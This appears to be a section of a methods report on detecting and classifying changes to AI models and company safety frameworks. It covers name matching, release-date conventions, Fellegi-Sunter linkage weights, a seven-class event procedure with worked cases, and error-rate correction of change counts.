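Some names are too vague to match to any one model. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to extract model names from the abstracts of medical papers, and excluded bare family names such as "Claude" and "ChatGPT". Dong and colleagues had kept papers with such names and assigned them the whole family's retirement date. Excluding these names avoids wrong links but loses data. In a hand check of 50 papers, GPT-4o's extraction was 96.2% accurate, and five-sixths of the errors were missed names. The remaining names can still be broad. For example, `gpt-4o` covers several snapshots.

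### Why release dates differ

Dates help match entries, but in different sources the dates can refer to different events. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) ordered 23 models by release. For OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.5, they used the date in the identifier. The GPT-5.6 identifiers contain no date, so they used the creation time that OpenAI's API reports. For Meta's and Alibaba's models, they used the day the developer created the Hugging Face repository.

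Nakajima and Mizuno note that these dates need not match public announcements. The API gives 23 June 2026 as GPT-5.6 Sol's creation date, 16 days before OpenAI released it. The date in GPT-5.5's identifier is the day OpenAI announced the model, a day before it reached API customers.

The choice of date can change the order of models from different companies, though not the order of any one company's models in the study. By these dates, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 came out two days before GPT-5.5, and using announcement dates could reverse that order. A tracker should store each date with its type. Otherwise, two entries for GPT-5.6 Sol dated 23 June and 9 July could be mistaken for two models.

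### Combining several clues

When names and dates don't settle whether two entries match, other fields can help. In 1969 the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published a method for weighing such evidence. *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide for the free linkage software Splink, explains the two probabilities the method uses for each field. The first, m, is the probability that the field agrees when two entries refer to the same thing. It falls below 1 if the data contain errors or the field can change. The second, u, is the probability that the field agrees by coincidence when the entries refer to different things.

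A field that agrees adds log₂(m / u) to the total weight, and one that disagrees adds log₂((1 − m) / (1 − u)), which is normally negative. Suppose someone tracking models suspects that a new one, Osprey, is Heron 2 under another name.

| Field | m | u | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tokenizer** | 0.99 | 0.20 | +2.31 | −6.32 |
| **Price** | 0.90 | 0.10 | +3.17 | −3.17 |
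| **Knowledge cutoff** | 0.95 | 0.10 | +3.25 | −4.17 |
| **Output test** | 0.95 | 0.02 | +5.57 | −4.29 |

The output test "agrees" if it finds no difference between the two models' replies. Its m is therefore one minus its false-alarm rate, and its u is one minus its power. The values here are for a test that wrongly reports a difference in 5% of identical pairs and detects 98% of different ones.

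The tracker also needs prior odds, which are the odds of a match before it looks at any field. Heron 2 is only one of many older models that Osprey might match, and most new models match none, so suppose the prior odds are 1 to 1,000. That is a weight of log₂(1/1,000) = −9.97. If all four fields agree, they add 14.30 and the total is 4.33, so the odds are 2^4.33, or about 20 to 1 for a match. The same answer comes from multiplying:

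(1/1,000) × 4.95 × 9 × 9.5 × 47.5 ≈ 20

The probability of a match is 20/21, or about 95%. Without the output test, it would be about 30%. If the price differed but the other three fields agreed, it would be about 20%.

The prior odds of a match matter as much as which fields agree. Comparing every pair of the 3,731 models in Epoch AI's tracker would take almost 7 million comparisons. If 100 of those pairs were really the same model, the prior odds of a match would be about 1 to 70,000. Even if the same four fields agreed, the odds would still be more than 3 to 1 against a match.

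The full rule has two thresholds, as Winkler (2000) explains in *Using the EM Algorithm for Weight Computation in the Fellegi-Sunter Model*. Pairs above the upper threshold are links, and pairs below the lower one are nonlinks. Pairs in between are possible links, which the user decides on later. Fellegi and Sunter proved that no other rule with the same two error rates leaves fewer pairs undecided, provided the user knows the true probabilities. A tracker that accepted links only at 100 to 1 would send Osprey to a person for review.

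Few trackers have enough confirmed renamings to measure m and u directly. Winkler estimates them from unlabelled pairs with the EM algorithm. It starts with guesses for m, u and the share of pairs that match, and uses them to calculate how likely each pair is to be a match. It then re-estimates m, u and the share from those results, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much. Different starting guesses can give different answers, so Winkler advises trying several.

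The weights can also reflect how common a value is. In Winkler's example, a shared surname is better evidence of a match if it is Zabrinsky than if it is Smith. Likewise, a shared price is better evidence that two models match if the price is unusual than if it is common.

### When the clues overlap

Adding the weights assumes that the fields are independent, which is often untrue of AI models. Two different models from one company may share a tokenizer, a price and a knowledge cutoff because they belong to the same product line. Counting these as three separate clues overstates the evidence that the records describe the same model.

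Suppose that 10% of pairs of different models have the same price, that half of those pairs also have the same cutoff, and that 80% of that half also share a tokenizer. All three fields then agree in 4% of pairs (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8), compared with 0.2% if the fields were independent (0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1). Agreement on all three therefore multiplies the odds that Osprey is Heron 2 by about 21 instead of 423, which makes those odds about even instead of 20 to 1.

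The output test may also overlap with the other fields, because related models are harder to tell apart. If the test on Osprey failed to distinguish related models a quarter of the time, as Gao and colleagues' test did with some Llama models, its u would be 0.25 and the odds would be about 12 to 1 against a match.

Winkler shows how to add terms for pairs of fields that tend to agree together, but expects users to model only a few such pairs because each one adds computation. A tracker can more simply treat tokenizer, price and cutoff as a single clue about the product line, then look for a different kind of evidence, such as a provenance test or a statement from the provider.

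### A procedure for classifying events

The following procedure is a synthesis of the methods described so far, and nobody has tested it as a whole. For each event, the tracker records four dates separately:

- when the label changed
- when the contents changed, meaning the weights, the text or another part of the served system
- when the behaviour changed
- when the provider's documents disclosed it

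Many of these dates will be intervals. If a model passes a test on 1 March and fails it on 1 April, its behaviour changed sometime between those dates. An unknown date should stay blank, because copying the label's date into the other columns can add false changes to the record or misdate real ones.

The tracker then runs the cheapest test that could settle the matter, and goes on to the next only if it doesn't.

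1. Compare hashes of the files, or of the cleaned text. A match settles whether the contents changed, but a mismatch doesn't.
2. Read the provider's changelog and the model name in API responses. These are free and often reveal a re-pointing.
3. If a score moved, check whether the test, the grader or the formula changed. Stored replies or a frozen reference model can show this.
4. Run an output test on the old and new versions, which can cost less than a dollar. A negative result settles the matter only if the test has high power.
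5. If the difference might matter, measure it with paired questions. For a policy, trace each commitment.

The results point to one of seven classes.

| Class | Evidence | Real change? |
|---|---|---|
| **Rename** | The label changed, and hashes or a powerful output test show the same contents | No |
| **Reissue** | The provider published the same document or model again | No |
| **Measurement change** | The test, grader or formula changed, and that accounts for the new result | No |
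| **Re-pointing** | An identifier leads to a different model | Yes |
| **Announced change** | The contents or behaviour changed under a fixed identifier or title, and the provider disclosed it | Yes |
| **Silent change** | The same, but the provider had disclosed nothing by a stated date | Yes |
| **Undetermined** | The tests conflict or lack power, or the old version is gone | Unknown |

A provider may or may not announce a re-pointing, so the tracker should record disclosure in a separate column. One event may also need two entries. For example, Arena's reuse of the name grok-imagine-image was both a rename and a re-pointing.

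Automated comparison can make a reissue look like a real change. The PDF of OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework contained one passage twice, with one copy laid over the other. When OpenAI replaced the file in June, software that compared the extracted text could have reported a deletion, though the commitments were the same. Zhu looked at the passage and coded the difference as not material.

### Five events classified

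The table applies the procedure to five events from earlier sections.

| Event | Label changed | Contents changed | Behaviour changed | Disclosed | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena's trinity-large becomes trinity-large-preview | April 2026 | No | Not tested | April 2026 | Rename |
| Google redirects `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25` | No | 6 May 2025 | May 2025 | May 2025 | Re-pointing |
| ChatGPT-5 responds better to delusions | No | Probably October 2025 | Between mid-August and early October 2025 | 27 October 2025 | Announced change, probably |
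| Meta replaces version 1.1 of its safety framework | No | Between February and 28 March 2025 | Not applicable | No | Silent change |
| METR's time horizons fall by up to 20% | No | No | No | March 2026 | Measurement change |

Three of these are quick to classify. Arena's changelog identifies the rename, although a cautious tracker would note that this classification relies on Arena's word. Google's changelog is enough to classify the redirect at the second step, and METR's notice about its coding error is enough to classify the time horizons at the third.

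Reviewers need a saved copy of the original file to detect the change in the Meta case, because the version number stayed the same. The two files' hashes could differ only because of spelling corrections, and the replacement did contain several. Someone has to trace the commitments from one file to the other to see that the change was material.

The ChatGPT-5 case shows why the label "silent" needs a date. A tracker would have been right to log the change as silent in early October 2025 and reclassify it on 27 October, when OpenAI disclosed its update. The word "probably" should stay because the link between that update and the test by Kirgis and colleagues is unconfirmed. If OpenAI replaced the snapshot behind the API name they tested, the change should be classified as re-pointing.

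### Checking the procedure on known cases

A tracker can learn how often the procedure is wrong only by running it on cases where the answer is known. Open-weight models make this possible because the tracker can host and alter them.

| Test case | Correct result |
|---|---|
| One snapshot, tested on two days | No change |
| The same weights under two names and in two file formats | Rename |
| A policy saved twice, with different menus around it | Reissue |
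| A different model behind the same name | Re-pointing |
| An edited system prompt with no notice | Silent change |
| "Six months" changed to "twelve months" in a policy, with no notice | Silent change |
| The same replies, marked by a new grader | Measurement change |

The person who applies the procedure shouldn't know which pairs are unchanged and which contain planted changes. The share of unchanged pairs that the procedure leaves unflagged gives its specificity, and the share of planted changes that it flags gives its sensitivity. The planted changes should include small ones, because a procedure tested only on swaps between unrelated models will look better than it is.

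The tracker needs to measure these rates for the procedure as a whole, because false alarms accumulate across its steps. In their study of AI-written abstracts, for example, Nakajima and Mizuno trained one detector for each of 23 models and set each detector to flag 1% of human-written abstracts. Yet 11.9% of the human-written abstracts were flagged by at least one detector. Independent errors would have given about 21% (1 − 0.99²³), so the detectors often wrongly flagged the same abstracts. Calibrating the 23 detectors as a single screen cut the false flags to about 1%, but the screen then missed one in six of the abstracts that the newest model had rewritten.

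Sensitivity can also fall sharply when a new generation of models arrives. A detector trained on Meta's earlier models caught 99.2% of the abstracts rewritten by Llama 4 Maverick, but only 3.8% of those rewritten by its successor, Muse-Glimmer. Detecting AI-written text is a different task from detecting a changed model, but both rely on tests calibrated on older models, so error rates from last year's models may not hold for this year's. The tests can also change. The company behind Pangram, a commercial detector in the study, retired the version that Nakajima and Mizuno had tested in September 2026.

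### Correcting a count

Once the tracker knows the two rates, it can correct its total. Suppose it examines 200 events and flags 40% of them, or 80, as real changes. Its sensitivity is 0.9 and its specificity is 0.8. If R is the true number of changes, the flags consist of 90% of the R real changes and 20% of the other 200 − R events:

80 = 0.9R + 0.2 × (200 − R)

This gives R = 40 / 0.7, or about 57. In general, if f is the share flagged, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity,

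true share = (f + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

About 51 of the 80 flags are real and 29 are false, and the procedure has missed about six changes. The correction fixes the total but doesn't identify the false flags, so someone has to review the individual events to find them.

The correction matters even more for trends. If the tracker flags 60 of 200 events (30%) the next year, down from 80, and its error rates stay the same, the number of flags falls by a quarter but the estimated number of real changes halves, to about 29.

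The accuracy of the corrected count depends on the accuracy of the estimated error rates. If the specificity of 0.8 came from 100 unchanged pairs, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.71 to 0.87. Over that range, the corrected count goes from 36 to 70. The same uncertainty about sensitivity matters less here, because most of the 200 events aren't real changes. The formula can give a negative number if the tracker flags less than 20% of the events, which suggests that the true specificity is higher than 0.8. Different kinds of event also need separate rates, since a method that works well on policy documents may work badly on API models.

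The list of events must include periods when nothing seemed to happen. If the tracker examines only new names and announcements, it will miss silent changes under old names, and no formula can recover them. One solution is to define the unit in advance, such as one model name in one month, and examine every unit or a random sample. Undetermined events need separate treatment. If 20 of the 200 remain undetermined, the tracker can correct the count for the other 180 and add a range of 0 to 20 for the rest.

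### Where the procedure fails

Hidden routing can make a monitor test the wrong model. Raman and colleagues warn that their OpenRouter usage data include traffic from customers who let the service choose a model for them. Suppose Larkfield's router sends easy questions to Heron Mini and hard ones to Heron 3. A monitor that sends only short prompts may never reach Heron 3, so it would miss any change there. Planting changes on an ordinary endpoint wouldn't reveal the problem, because this would only measure how well the monitor detects changes in a model that its prompts reach.

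A version can't be compared with others if no copy survives. Zhu searched for every public version of twelve companies' safety frameworks and couldn't retrieve three known to exist. An incomplete copy can be worse than none if it makes a comparison show changes that didn't happen. Naver's 2024 framework survives publicly only as a summary page in English, so some commitments that appear new in the next version may have been in the original. Zhu warns that the count of additions for that pair of versions is too high.

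Terms of service can keep a company's models out of a record. Nakajima and Mizuno excluded Anthropic's models because of the company's requirements and how they planned to use the outputs. If researchers test some companies' models less often, the record will show fewer of their changes, and those models may look more stable than they are. A tracker that compares companies should therefore publish the number of tests as well as the number of changes.

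People can also agree on every fact and disagree about whether a change is material. In August 2025 xAI replaced its safety framework two days after publishing it. The only change was to remove AISI, a government AI safety institute, from the organisations it credited with helping to identify topics for its biological-weapons filter. Zhu coded the edit as not material, but someone studying governments' role in AI safety might count it.

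High agreement between coders can hide how hard such cases are. Zhu had a Claude model recode 249 entries on which earlier automated runs had disagreed with the existing codes. The model agreed with Zhu on whether a change was material 93% of the time, yet Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.43. About 93% of these entries were material, so two coders who assigned the labels at random in those proportions would agree about 87% of the time. Zhu's published data list what each material change altered, such as the scope of a commitment or who has to act, so readers who prefer a different standard of materiality can redo the count.
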